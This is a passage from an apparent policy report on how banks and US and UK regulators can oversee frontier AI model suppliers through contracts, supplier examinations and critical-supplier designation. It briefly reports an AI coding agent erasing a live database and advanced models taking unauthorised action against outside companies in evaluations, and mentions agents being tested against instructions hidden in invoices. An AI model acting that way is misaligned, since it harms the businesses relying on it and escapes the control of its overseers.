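| Subcontractors | Notice of their use, and in some cases a right to refuse them | The names of the companies that host the model and of the one that built it |
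| Data use | No use or disclosure of the bank's or its customers' information beyond what the service or the law requires | A ban on training future models on its payment records |
| Exit | Reasonable time to move the work, and the return or destruction of data | Access to the old version until a replacement passes its tests |

The agencies' clause on notice is general and fits AI poorly. Its examples of significant changes are mergers, new subcontractors and the departure of key staff. A new model version could matter more to the bank than any of these, but the bank would have to write its own clause to cover it. A good clause would name the version in use, set a minimum notice period and require the supplier to keep that version running while the bank tests the next.

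Escrow, which the agencies recommend that banks consider when buying software, is close to unworkable for frontier models. In escrow, a neutral party holds the source code and hands it over to the bank if, say, the supplier goes bankrupt. For a frontier model, the neutral party would hold the weights. A developer is unlikely to deposit its most valuable asset for the benefit of one customer, and many banks would lack the computers to run the model.

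One suggested exit term lets the bank leave on reasonable notice and without penalty if its main federal regulator formally directs it to. The developer would then lose a customer if the regulator ordered the bank to stop using the payment agent. Without this term, the bank might have to keep paying for a service it is no longer allowed to use.

### A model bought through a cloud platform

Suppose the bank gets the model behind its payment agent from the cloud company that already hosts many of its systems. This arrangement involves at least two contracts. The bank's contract with the cloud company covers matters such as hosting, security and billing. The cloud company's contract with the developer allows it to offer the model. The bank is not a party to that second contract and has probably never seen it.

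There may also be a third contract, between the bank and the developer. In its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic mentions a "Marketplace Provider" separate from both Anthropic and its customer, so it evidently expects some customers to buy through a marketplace and still accept its terms. Whether the bank has such a contract depends on the platform.

If the bank has no contract with the developer, the developer is the cloud company's subcontractor, which bankers call a fourth party. The bank can enforce its audit clause against the cloud company, but it can inspect the developer only if the cloud company has obtained that right and can pass it on. For a subcontractor this important, the agencies suggest that the bank ask the cloud company for audit results and performance reports. They also suggest making the cloud company liable for what the developer does.

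Bank trade groups want banks to have less responsibility for fourth parties, the subcontractors of their suppliers. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026), published in May, four industry bodies asked the agencies to confirm that a bank's obligations extend only to companies it has a contract with. A bank that uses a cloud company would check how well that company manages its subcontractors and trust it to pass the expectations down to them. The groups added that banks can face legal obstacles even when they ask to see a supplier's contract with a subcontractor.

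That is sensible for most subcontractors, because no bank can inspect every company in its suppliers' supply chains. It works badly when the subcontractor makes the product the bank is buying. For example, a cloud company can explain an outage in its service, but probably not why another developer's model misread an invoice.

OpenAI's services agreement is one example of the terms a direct customer gets by default when a developer changes its model. OpenAI may update its services periodically, and it promises to notify the customer if an update materially reduces what the services can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' written notice to do so, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a record of the terms as of August 2026.

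Neither the notice nor the deadline helps much with the payment agent. A new version might be better at nearly everything but handle ambiguous payment instructions differently. OpenAI would not have reduced the service, so it would probably owe the bank no notice under this clause. If the clause did apply, the bank would have about a week to decide on a change that could take two months to test. The clause would give it the right to leave, but not to keep the old version.

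Developers often let business customers stay on a specific version of a model for a while and announce in advance when they will retire it, which reduces the problem considerably. But a developer can change this practice unless it has committed to it by contract, and a bank that buys through a cloud company needs that commitment from both the cloud company and the developer.

When the developer retires the version, the bank has to get a replacement through its tests in time or go back to having people approve and release the payments. Its own fallback plan then matters more than any right against the developer. Johnson, in *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, a note for the Consumer Bankers Association, asks what a bank would do if its fraud detection depended on a single AI model. She also repeats an example from a former acting head of the OCC, in which an AI coding agent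 reportedly erased a company's live database in nine seconds, too fast for any notice clause to help. The trade groups therefore want examiners to put more weight on "circuit breakers", the controls and contract rights that let a bank detect a failing system, isolate it and switch to something else.

The service can also stop because of a problem further up the supply chain. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025, archived by ConductAtlas, cover suspensions that occur because one of Anthropic's own vendors cuts off something the service needs. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. A dispute between two companies the bank has never dealt with could therefore stop the payment agent, and under these terms the bank would bear the loss.

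### Open-weight models

The bank could instead download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run, and install it on its own machines. The developer may never learn that the bank is using it. The bank accepts a licence, but such licences mostly set out what the user may do and usually contain no promises about the model. The bank has nobody to audit, and nobody owes it a warning, an incident report or compensation.

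It is unclear whether the guidance on suppliers covers a free model that a bank downloads. The agencies define its scope broadly, as any business arrangement "by contract or otherwise", and add that a relationship can exist without a contract or payment. A strict examiner could argue that relying on a developer's free model is such a relationship. But downloading a public file is hard to describe as an arrangement between two parties, and it is very different from the agencies' examples, such as referral deals and joint ventures.

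In April, the OCC and the other agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance on model risk, which might otherwise have covered a model that the bank runs itself. A bank could therefore run its payment agent on an open-weight model without either of the two detailed texts clearly applying. It would still have a general duty to operate safely, and it would still face the questions in the OCC's framework for examiners, which has a component on suppliers.

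Possessing the model gives the bank some protections that it would struggle to get by contract. Nobody else can alter or withdraw the model, so its test results stay valid as long as the bank doesn't change the system. Customers' data need not leave the building. However, the bank takes on other risks, because it may know little about the training data and no one has to supply a fix if a flaw is discovered. A consultant hired to install and maintain the model could make contractual promises only about the consultant's own work.

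A supervisor who cares mainly about the bank's resilience might well prefer this arrangement to a rented model that keeps changing. But it gives the supervisor no indirect influence over the developer, which would not lose a paying customer even if the supervisor ordered the bank to stop using the model.

### What suppliers will sign

Banks often lack the bargaining power to get information, audit rights or contractual protection from dominant suppliers, particularly in cloud computing and AI, according to a May 2026 report by the Consumer Bankers Association and other trade groups. The groups argue that banks "cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere". Their report grew out of a roundtable whose participants included JPMorgan Chase, Capital One, PNC, current and former regulators, and Anthropic.

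Some suppliers fail to meet banks' demands for reasons other than refusal. The groups say that many newer and smaller technology companies don't know what banks have to ask for, though a developer with enough banking customers could learn. They also concede that an AI supplier acting in complete good faith may be unable to explain its system as fully as banks' due diligence assumes, a problem that more bargaining power would not fix.

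This evidence has limits. The participants spoke on condition that their remarks would not be attributed, and the groups do not name the suppliers that refused terms or count the refusals. The groups also have an interest in the answer, because they want examiners to stop criticising banks for failing to get information that no supplier will sell them.

Still, the developers' published terms support the same conclusion. The agencies suggest that a bank may want to reserve the right to conduct its own audits. Anthropic offers customers audit reports such as SOC 2 Type II, in which an independent auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. These reports are useful evidence about security, but they do not show whether the model will handle payments correctly.

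The liability terms are further from what supervisors want. The agencies tell banks to consider whether any cap on liability is proportionate to what the bank could lose. Under OpenAI's terms, neither side is liable for indirect or consequential damages, which could include much of the harm from a failed payment system. ConductAtlas also notes that Anthropic and its customers can each end their agreement even if the other has done nothing wrong, though the notice periods differ.

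Banks have even less assurance of access to restricted models. Anthropic may suspend or end its special access programmes "with notice, if any", depending on each programme's terms, so a bank that uses such a model to find flaws in its own systems cannot count on keeping access.

These are standard terms, and a very large bank can presumably negotiate better ones. How much better is hard to know, since companies rarely publish negotiated contracts. A community bank probably has to accept the standard terms or do without. In 2023 the agencies advised banks with little negotiating power to consider whether they can accept the remaining risk and, if not, to find another supplier or do the work themselves. Few banks can build a frontier model, so in practice doing the work themselves means using an open-weight model or no model.

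### The 2026 revision

Banks at the roundtable said the guidance gives them some leverage. When a supplier, including an AI company, refuses a request, they can point to the passage where the agencies recommend it. The banks worried that the agencies would shorten the text, as they had just done with the guidance on model risk, and asked them to keep the detail.

The agencies did the opposite. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes their draft of 11 September, which drops the lists of factors to consider in contracts and monitoring, as well as the category of critical activities. A bank would instead concentrate on relationships whose disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law or has a material likelihood of doing material harm to its finances. Examiners would take account of the bank's "reasonable judgment"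 about its risks, and would not act merely because it had departed from the guidance.

The 2023 guidance remains in place. The agencies plan to withdraw it when they finalise the new guidance, and they have extended the deadline for comments from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

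The agencies reasonably complain that the old text is overly detailed. The trade groups themselves reported that some examiners treat it as a checklist and expect the same paperwork for a trivial supplier as for a vital one. Banks want a long list to use in negotiations with suppliers, but they want examiners to hold them to a shorter one. The trade groups would keep the list and train examiners to use it with more judgment. If the agencies adopt their draft unchanged, a bank's lawyer will have less to cite when a developer declines an audit. That would weaken indirect oversight, though it is hard to say by how much, because the only evidence that the lists ever persuaded a supplier comes from the banks.

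On the day they published the draft, the agencies issued a statement on community banks' dealings with core service providers, the companies that run a bank's basic account and transaction records. They had asked for evidence on the subject in the Federal Register's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks’ Engagement with Core Service Providers* (2025). Campbell (2026) reported in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* that regulators said these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their due diligence. Banks make much the same complaint about AI companies, but the statement was about core service providers.

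### Could banks move developers together?

More than 4,000 US banking organisations must manage the risks their suppliers pose, and many send the same suppliers similar questions. The trade groups propose a "common app", a standard set of information that a supplier would provide once for all its banking customers. This would take a developer less work than answering each bank separately, and refusing would mean turning down the whole industry's business. The agencies said in 2023 that banks might gain by negotiating as a group, and Morrison Foerster note that the new draft also recognises consortia and standard-setting organisations. Banks that bargain jointly would still have to comply with antitrust law.

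The security standards for handling payment cards are a precedent. Card networks imposed them on merchants and processors largely by contract, and the agencies now mention reports on compliance with them as something a bank might ask a supplier for. But a card network can cut off a merchant that ignores its standards, and the merchant then loses its card sales. Banks don't have that leverage over a developer, which can still sell to everyone else.

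The trade groups also want banks to be able to tell the agencies when a supplier withholds necessary information. The agencies could then spot patterns and perhaps decide which suppliers to examine under the Bank Service Company Act. A supplier that knew about the reports might cooperate more even before an examination.

The argument against collective pressure is that developers also sell to software companies, governments and the public, and most of these customers don't need clauses written for bank examiners. Banks have few suppliers to choose from because, as the trade groups point out, building frontier models takes more capital than almost any company can raise. Switching is also expensive, since a bank has to rebuild its software around the new model and repeat its tests.

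The trade groups overstate this when they treat cloud companies and model developers alike. Moving a bank's systems to another cloud can be an enormous project, but several developers compete to sell models, and Breeden estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. For a task like checking invoices, a model some months behind the best may be good enough. A bank that has built its payment agent to run on either of two models can credibly threaten to leave.

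There is little direct evidence for either view. Anthropic's audit reports and its presence at the roundtable show that at least one frontier developer wants such customers and will do some work to keep them. JPMorganChase's early access to Mythos Preview suggests that a developer will listen to a very large bank. Neither example shows that banks forced a developer to accept a term it didn't want, and the trade groups cite no such case. The published terms and the banks' complaints are better evidence for the pessimists, but they reflect what an average customer is offered more than what a united industry could get.

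Banks have the best chance of getting terms that other business customers also want, such as longer notice, stable versions and faster incident reports. They have much less reason to bargain over what a developer trains or releases to others. A bank that rejected a supplier over this would lose a useful tool while its competitors kept theirs, and the agencies' guidance covers only the risks a supplier poses to the bank itself.

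Banks and the wider financial system would both benefit from a contract term requiring suppliers to warn banks before releasing a model with much stronger hacking abilities. Anthropic voluntarily gave its selected partners something like this in April. Such a clause would give banks time to patch their systems, but it would not let them stop the release.

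## Direct examination of bank service providers in the United States

A bank can inspect its supplier only as far as their contract allows, but the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets the federal banking agencies examine some suppliers directly, regardless of the contract. Of the agencies' existing powers, this one comes closest to letting them examine a frontier developer. But the Act covers only certain services, and it is unsettled whether selling access to a general AI model is one of them.

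### What the Act covers

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, small banks set up joint ventures to clear cheques and do other routine work more cheaply. Heidi Richards's *Time to Admit the Limits of the Bank Service Company Act* traces the Act to this early outsourcing. Richards, who managed the Federal Reserve Board's supervision of bank technology in the late 1990s, writes that banks at first had to guarantee by contract that regulators would have access to the service companies. Congress gave the agencies more direct authority over outside suppliers in 1978, and the present section on examinations dates from 1982, according to the U.S. Code.

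The current wording, in U.S. Congress' *Bank Service Company Act* (2019), an official compilation, treats two kinds of company differently. A "bank service company" belongs entirely to one or more insured banks. Its regulator can examine the whole company as if it were a bank, and can use the same enforcement powers against it. An independent supplier comes under section 7(c), which applies if two conditions hold:

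- A bank that a federal agency regularly examines gets another company to do work for it, "by contract or otherwise".
- The work is a service that the Act authorises bank service companies to perform.

The bank's agency can then regulate and examine the supplier's performance of that service "to the same extent" as if the bank were doing the work on its own premises. The bank must also notify the agency within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first.

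The words "to the same extent" both grant a power and limit it. Suppose section 7(c) covers the payment agent from the earlier sections, which uses a frontier developer's model to release customers' payments. An examiner could ask the developer anything she could have asked the bank if it had run the agent itself, but nothing more. Her authority is also limited to the performance of the service and does not make her the developer's supervisor.

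The services Congress listed in Section 3 are sorting and posting cheques and deposits, computing interest, preparing and mailing statements, and "any other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Section 4 adds work, other than taking deposits, that the banks owning a service company could lawfully do themselves. It also adds activities that Federal Reserve regulations allowed for companies that own banks just before a major banking law of November 1999, including processing and transmitting financial, banking or economic data.

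### How the agencies have used it

Examiners began by visiting suppliers to understand the software that small banks were buying. The visits turned into formal examinations with reports and findings, and eventually covered more than 200 technology companies. This was efficient because examiners could learn something about every bank that used a supplier from a single visit.

The agencies coordinate this work through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a joint body set up in 1979. By 1982 they were concentrating on the largest national suppliers, including core service providers, payment processors and some global payment networks. The agencies have never published the list of these suppliers, but Richards puts the number at between 12 and 20 over the years.

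An examination focuses on the services a supplier provides to banks and the main technical and operational controls around them, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Fintechs May Be Subject To The Bank Service Company Act* (2021). Examiners may find weaknesses that the supplier has to correct. They finish by rating the supplier, which determines how much attention it gets afterwards.

Only banks that use the supplier receive the report, and neither they nor the supplier may disclose what is in it. The agencies feared that suppliers would advertise a federal examination as a seal of approval. The secrecy makes the reports less useful for choosing a supplier, because a bank cannot read a supplier's report until it has become a customer. According to the law firm Covington, the OCC asked in November 2025 whether it should share parts of the reports with more banks.

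The reports can also arrive late. The FDIC's inspector general found in 2023 that the agency took up to six months to distribute them, and that they were often outdated by then. Such a delay is already too long for a payment processor, and it would be worse for an AI model because the developer might have replaced the version described in the report.

Cloud computing is the nearest precedent for AI. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia to examine the company's cloud business. Like an AI model, a cloud platform is a general product used by companies of every kind, so a broad customer base has evidently not stopped the agencies from examining a provider.

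The agencies have made one notable rule under the Act, in 2021. If an incident disrupts a covered service for four hours or more, the supplier must tell the affected banks as soon as possible, and a bank must tell its regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours. Richards is sceptical about most uses of the Act but approves of this one because it solves a specific problem with little burden. If renting out a model is a covered service, a developer must already warn its bank customers of such disruptions, whether or not regulators ever examine it.

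### Does a developer perform a covered service?

The payment agent is arguably covered because it does work a clerk would otherwise do. It reads invoices, checks them against account records and releases payments. The bank sends the data to the developer's computers, which process it and return an answer. According to the American Bankers Association's *Bank Service Company Act*, the agencies have long read the duty to notify as including data processing, internet banking and mobile banking. Congress listed none of these by name. If software that lets a customer make a payment by phone is close enough to the old clerical tasks to be covered, an agent that releases the payment should be too.

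Some of the OCC's recent language supports this view. In its November 2025 Federal Register notice, it listed AI and cloud storage among the "other essential functions" that suppliers perform for community banks. It reminded those suppliers that "certain services" are open to regulation and examination, and suggested that even billing for a service may be. However, it did not specify which AI services it meant.

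The argument against coverage is that the developer sells a tool and the bank does the work. A bank buys a clerical service when it sends its letters to a typing bureau, but not when it types them in a word processor. A frontier model resembles the word processor in that the developer sells much the same product to hospitals, law firms and students. The bank writes the instructions, connects the model to its payment system and decides what the model may do.

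A developer's lawyers would also point to the wording of the list. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like the specific items before it, and a system that can write software or discuss philosophy isn't much like posting interest to accounts. *The Limits of the Bank Service Company Act* (Cunningham 2024), a Duke Law Journal note, likewise describes the power as covering "enumerated services". They could add that if every tool that helps with clerical work counted, banks would have to notify their regulators about each spreadsheet and email subscription.

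Whether section 7(c) applies depends on what the supplier does for the bank, which weakens the argument about general products. A company that processes payroll for many kinds of business, for example, still processes the bank's payroll. Who runs the model matters more than whether other businesses also use it.

| How the bank gets the model | Who runs it | The case for reaching the developer |
|---|---|---|
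| Rents it from the developer to release payments | Developer | Fairly strong: the developer's computers do clerical work for the bank |
| Rents it from the developer as a general office assistant | Developer | Mixed: summarising account records may qualify, but drafting a speech probably does not |
| Rents it from a cloud company that runs it | Cloud company | Weak: the developer has supplied software to the company performing the service |
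| Buys a core provider's product with the model inside | Core provider, developer or both | Depends on whether the developer does part of the processing |
| Downloads open weights | Bank | Very weak: no outside company performs anything |

Fiserv, one of the largest core providers, launched agentOS, for example, a set of AI agents developed with OpenAI, in May 2026, according to *The joy of liability* (2026) from AI4FIs, a newsletter on AI for financial institutions. The agents work on deposits, lending, risk and payments. Examiners already visit Fiserv every year, so they could ask how it tests the agents and what it would do if OpenAI's model failed. They could learn a good deal about OpenAI this way without deciding whether OpenAI itself performs a covered service.

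The agencies could argue that the words "by contract or otherwise" let them examine the developer even if the bank has no contract with it. That argument is plausible when the developer's machines process the bank's data, but much less so when the cloud company runs its own copy of the model and the developer never handles the data.

### Who decides what the words mean

Until 2024 the agencies had a good chance of settling the question themselves. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they preferred another. "Similar functions" is ambiguous, and treating a rented model as data processing is reasonable, so a judge would probably have had to accept that reading.

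The Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now use their own judgment about what a statute means, as Simpson Thacher's *Supreme Court Decisions* (2024) explains. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently for a long time. That helps the agencies more on data processing in general than on frontier models, where they have no long-standing position.

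Congress can also give an agency discretion in the statute. Section 7(d) of the Act lets the agencies issue regulations and orders "necessary" to carry out the Act's purposes and prevent evasions, so they could try to define AI services by rule. But courts do not always read such general powers broadly. In August the ABA Banking Journal (2026) covered a tax case in which Judge David Tapp of the US Court of Federal Claims, relying on *Loper Bright*, held that the Treasury had lacked authority to issue a regulation because its general rule-making power did not let it erase a distinction Congress had drawn between two groups of taxpayers.

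The agencies would have a stronger legal case than the Treasury had, because they would be interpreting a phrase that Congress left open. A rule covering models that process a bank's payments or account records on the supplier's computers would have a reasonable chance in court, but one covering everything a developer sells to a bank would probably fail.

The courts may never decide the question. Some suppliers have objected to examination, but as far as Richards knows, none has formally challenged the agencies' authority. A developer that wants to sell to banks might choose to accept an examination rather than sue the banks' regulators.

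### Security, testing and release

Even if the payment agent is a covered service, the Act limits what an examiner can inspect at the developer. The limit depends on how closely her request relates to the bank's payments.

An examiner's claim to authority is strongest on the security and reliability of the service. She could ask how the AI developer separates the bank's data from other customers' data, which employees can see it, how the system recovers from an outage and how quickly the developer reports a breach. Examiners already ask payment processors these questions. If the developer's controls were poor, she could ask it to improve them.

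Direct examination could also make the model harder to steal. The computers that run the payment agent hold the model's weights, and some controls protect both the weights and the bank's data. If an examiner found that too many employees had access, fixing that might help protect the weights too. But her authority would cover only the systems that serve banks, and the developer may keep other copies of the weights elsewhere.

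It is less clear what an examiner could ask about testing. If the bank had built the agent itself, she could ask for evidence that it pays the right people and resists instructions hidden in an invoice. She could presumably ask the developer for the same evidence. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026) urges regulators to examine suppliers' model risk, since banks often can't get test results from them. An examiner might be able to get those results, but she would have few written standards for judging them, because the model risk guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

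A developer's tests of hacking ability are a borderline case. The developer might object that the bank is buying payment processing, so the model's skill at attacking other companies is irrelevant. The examiner could reply that the agent works inside the bank's network, and that advanced models have already taken unauthorised action against outside companies during evaluations. A bank would want to know whether its own agent could do the same. The examiner might obtain the results that bear on the agent's behaviour at the bank this way, but would not obviously be entitled to all of the developer's safety tests, such as those on biological weapons.

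This authority almost certainly doesn't cover training or release. The developer trains the model before performing any service for the bank, and releases it to the rest of the world for other customers. An agency might argue that it could regulate training if the bank did it on its own premises. But the bank asked the developer to process payments, not to train a new model. Covington drew a similar line between regulating specific services for a bank and trying to regulate technology companies more broadly when it discussed the OCC's other ideas about suppliers.

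An attempt to control training or release would face another legal objection. The Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance, and a law about clerical services for banks contains no clear instruction about frontier AI.

At most, an agency could try to stop a developer from moving the payment agent to a new version before testing it properly. The developer could comply by keeping its bank customers on the old version, without delaying the new version's release to everyone else. An attacker who uses the new version against the bank's other software is not using a service the developer performs for the bank.

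### If a developer refused

The Act gives the agencies broad power to examine independent suppliers but is vague about penalties. Congress expressly applied the banking agencies' main enforcement provision to bank-owned service companies but did not do so for outside suppliers in section 7(c). The agencies can argue that the power to regulate a service to the same extent as a bank's own work includes the power to enforce. They can also cite their authority to issue orders under section 7(d).

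A separate law, the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, lets the agencies act against an independent contractor that, as Covington notes, knowingly or recklessly took part in certain unlawful conduct affecting a bank. The conduct must also have caused, or be likely to cause, more than a minimal loss to the bank or a significant adverse effect on it. The law could apply to a developer that knew its payment agent was sending money to the wrong accounts and kept quiet, but it would be hard to use against one that merely declined to hand over test results.

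Richards found few public enforcement actions under the Act. In 1999 the agencies reached a written agreement with First Data, a payments company, about its preparations for the year 2000 computer problem. They reached another in 2013 with Jack Henry, which sells software to banks, over weak disaster recovery planning. Both companies agreed to the terms, but Richards doubts that the agencies have clear authority to impose cease-and-desist orders or fines on an outside supplier.

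The trade groups also ask whether an agency could take the milder step of sending a "matter requiring attention", the written finding it uses with banks, directly to a supplier. They think the legal obstacles are "not obviously insurmountable". If an agency can do this, the OCC would presumably have to meet the same narrow test of material harm that it now applies to banks, because it has no more power over a supplier than over a bank.

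The agencies' most reliable way to penalize a developer is still through the banks. If a developer refused examination, an agency could tell the banks it supervises that relying on that developer was unsafe, and could order them to stop if it had legal grounds. The developer would then lose some customers.

### Mythos and the calls for more examinations

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, spoke about Mythos at an FSOC meeting on 27 April 2026. In her remarks, which the Federal Reserve published on 1 May as *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (Bowman, 2026), she said regulators would "continue to consider effective supervisory approaches" as they learned more about Mythos and similar tools. That is much less than preparing to send examiners to Anthropic, which the headline of Roland's (2026) coverage, *US banking regulators mulling how to supervise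 Anthropic's Mythos AI, Bowman says*, could suggest.

Her specific proposals concerned banks. She wanted regulators to follow new developments, coordinate across government, tell banks about the risks and review their own expectations regularly. She reported that banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to Mythos. She did not mention the Bank Service Company Act or propose examining a developer. She argued more broadly that supervision should not hold back innovation, and in July she called for a lighter touch on low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026).

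Examiners began asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (June 2026).

Banks have asked the agencies to use the Act more, though mostly against a different group of suppliers. Banks and financial technology companies urged regulators to increase their supervision of core providers under the Act in responses to the OCC's request for information in January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Urge OCC to Increase Scrutiny of Core Service Providers* (2026). They complained that core providers make it hard to switch supplier or add other companies' products. The three largest core providers served more than 70% of US depository institutions in 2022, according to a survey the OCC cited.

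Fiserv doubted that new regulation was needed. In its letter, quoted in American Banker's *Banks say core provider power needs to be checked*, it pointed out that the agencies had designated it a "Significant Service Provider" under the Act and examined it every year. These examinations have evidently not resolved its customers' complaints about competition and fees, but examiners were mainly checking technology and controls.

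The trade groups are more cautious about AI developers. They do not recommend relying on the Act immediately, because the agencies have too few examiners, its scope is uncertain, and large technology companies are hard to examine with methods designed for banks. They want the agencies to study how to use the Act more systematically and, if it proves inadequate, to ask Congress to change it.

In the meantime, they suggest that the agencies announce that they are prepared to examine suppliers that repeatedly refuse banks' reasonable requests. This would take little effort and might persuade a developer that wants to avoid an examination. But the developer's lawyers would soon work out how uncertain the agencies' authority is, and the threat would weaken if the agencies never examined anyone.

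Richards is more pessimistic. She estimates that about 600 of some 10,000 federal bank examiners specialise in technology, and doubts that they are equipped to assess sophisticated global technology companies. She also warns that enthusiastic use of the Act could extend bank regulation far into the technology industry without clear goals or accountability. She would keep the Act for narrow purposes and give the agencies clearer emergency powers, for example to demand information quickly from a failing supplier or take over its operations.

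The trade groups reply that the agencies would not need many examiners because there are only a handful of large cloud companies and model developers. They are right about the numbers, but even a few examinations could be very difficult. Both sides would like clearer law, as would Cunningham, who argues that Congress should revise the Act's scope and enforcement powers, though the agencies could make the process more transparent without waiting for Congress.

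There is no public sign that the agencies have ever examined a frontier developer under the Act. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the agencies published their reports or the list of companies they examine. But Fiserv could disclose its designation, and no developer has announced one. The trade groups, whose roundtable included current and former regulators, also described closer oversight of AI developers as something for the future.

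### The gap for credit unions

Credit unions are member-owned institutions that take deposits and make loans much as banks do. Their federal regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), has no authority to examine their technology suppliers. Congress included credit unions in the Act's definition of a depository institution but gave the power to examine suppliers only to the federal banking agencies, which do not include the NCUA. The NCUA had temporary authority to examine suppliers around 2000, but it expired at the end of 2001.

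The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2015 that Congress consider granting the power. It repeated the recommendation in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), because credit unions increasingly depend on outside companies for AI. As of February 2025, Congress had not acted.

Boulder Dam Federal Credit Union was one of the first six institutions to use Fiserv's agents. The NCUA can ask the credit union how it uses the agents, but can examine Fiserv or OpenAI only with that company's consent.

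## The United Kingdom's regime for critical suppliers

The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as critical whatever kind of service it sells. British regulators therefore do not have to argue that a rented AI model does something like clerical work for a bank, as American examiners would before inspecting a frontier developer. Once a company is designated, the regulators can make rules for it and give it orders. By late November 2026 the Treasury had designated nine companies, none of them for developing AI models.

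### From recommendation to designation

The regime grew out of concern about cloud computing. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) began monitoring financial firms' shared dependence on outside suppliers in 2017. In 2021 it concluded that this dependence could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators had more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). In 2023 Parliament added a chapter on "critical third parties" (CTPs) to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. Designation normally takes five steps:

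1. **Recommendation.** The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA propose a supplier to the Treasury, which can also act without a proposal.
2. **Test.** Under section 312L, the Treasury must believe that a failure or disruption in the supplier's services to financial firms "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It has to consider how much the services matter to activities that are essential to the economy or the financial system. It also has to consider how many firms use the supplier, and of what type.
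3. **Consultation.** The Treasury consults the three regulators and writes to the supplier, which usually has three months to respond.
4. **Decision.** The Treasury generally expects to decide within another three months.
5. **Designation.** The Treasury makes regulations naming the company. Neither House of Parliament debates or approves them.

The Treasury designates a legal entity, but it also tells the company which services it considers material. The regulators review those services periodically and can change the list. They can also recommend that the Treasury remove a company from the regime.

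Because the test depends on the Treasury's opinion, a company that objected would probably have to persuade a court that the Treasury had acted unreasonably or unfairly. That is harder than challenging the US agencies over the Bank Service Company Act, where a judge would decide independently what the Act means.

### Duties, powers and sanctions

The regulators' rules, published in November 2024, have been in force since January 2025 but apply to a company only once the Treasury designates it. They cover governance, supply chains, cyber resilience, changes to systems, and incident handling and reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). They also set six broad principles, such as acting prudently and being open and cooperative with each regulator. The PRA Rulebook's *Critical Third Parties* provides for exercises in which a company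 tests its response plan by simulating a severe but plausible incident.

Suppose an outage at a designated cloud company stops payments at several banks. The company has to keep the regulators and the affected firms informed and cooperate while it restores the service. Afterwards, a regulator could demand records of what went wrong, require a review by an outside expert and order the company to fix the cause. Claims Journal (2024) explained that these reviews, known as section 166 reports, are similar to those that financial firms already undergo.

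| Power | What a regulator can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Impose lasting duties on designated companies | The duties must relate to services for financial firms |
| Information | Demand documents from the company or others in its corporate group | The regulator must reasonably need them for this regime |
| Skilled-person review | Get a report from an outside expert | The expert reports on the company but cannot give it orders |
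| Investigation | Appoint investigators and seek a warrant to enter premises | There must be signs of a breach |
| Direction | Order the company to do something, or not to do it | The order must advance the regulator's legal objectives |
| Censure | Publish a statement that the company broke a requirement | The company gets a warning first |
| Limits on service | Ban the company from serving financial firms, or set conditions | The measure must not threaten financial stability or confidence |

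A regulator must consult the other two before using any of these powers. The company can appeal to an independent tribunal against a direction, a censure or a limit on its services.

A direction can take effect immediately if the regulator reasonably considers that necessary. If the direction is meant to reduce a threat to the financial system, the company is immune from claims for damages over what it does to comply, unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights law. A cloud company ordered to disconnect a compromised system could therefore do so without fear of being sued by the customers it cut off.

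The sanctions are weaker than this list suggests. The chapter gives regulators no power to fine a designated company. The most severe sanction is a ban on serving financial firms, which a regulator can impose only if it is satisfied that the ban will not threaten financial stability or confidence. But the Treasury designated the company because losing its services could threaten them. An immediate and total ban would therefore be very hard to justify, although a regulator might stop the company from taking on new financial customers or make it improve one service.

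Regulators can also forbid banks to use the supplier. This power is useful when a foreign supplier ignores British orders, because regulators can enforce the ban against the banks even if the supplier's staff and computers are beyond their reach.

A bank gets no new right to compensation if its supplier breaks the rules. The Act excludes the provision under which people can sometimes sue over a breach of financial regulators' rules, so the bank still depends on its contract. The bank also remains responsible for checking the supplier and having a fallback.

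### The Treasury Committee's demand and the nine designations

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, opened an inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025. It received 84 written submissions, as well as correspondence from six major AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

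When the committee reported on 20 January 2026, the regime had been in force for more than a year, but the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* also noted the delay. The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

It published the official replies on 16 April. The Treasury was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions that year, as Regulation Tomorrow summarised, but it did not promise to include an AI developer. The Bank of England was committed to the regime, and the FPC would monitor whether it reduced the risks suppliers pose to the financial system. The FCA focused on how existing rules apply to financial firms' use of AI, including their duties to consumers and the personal accountability of senior managers.

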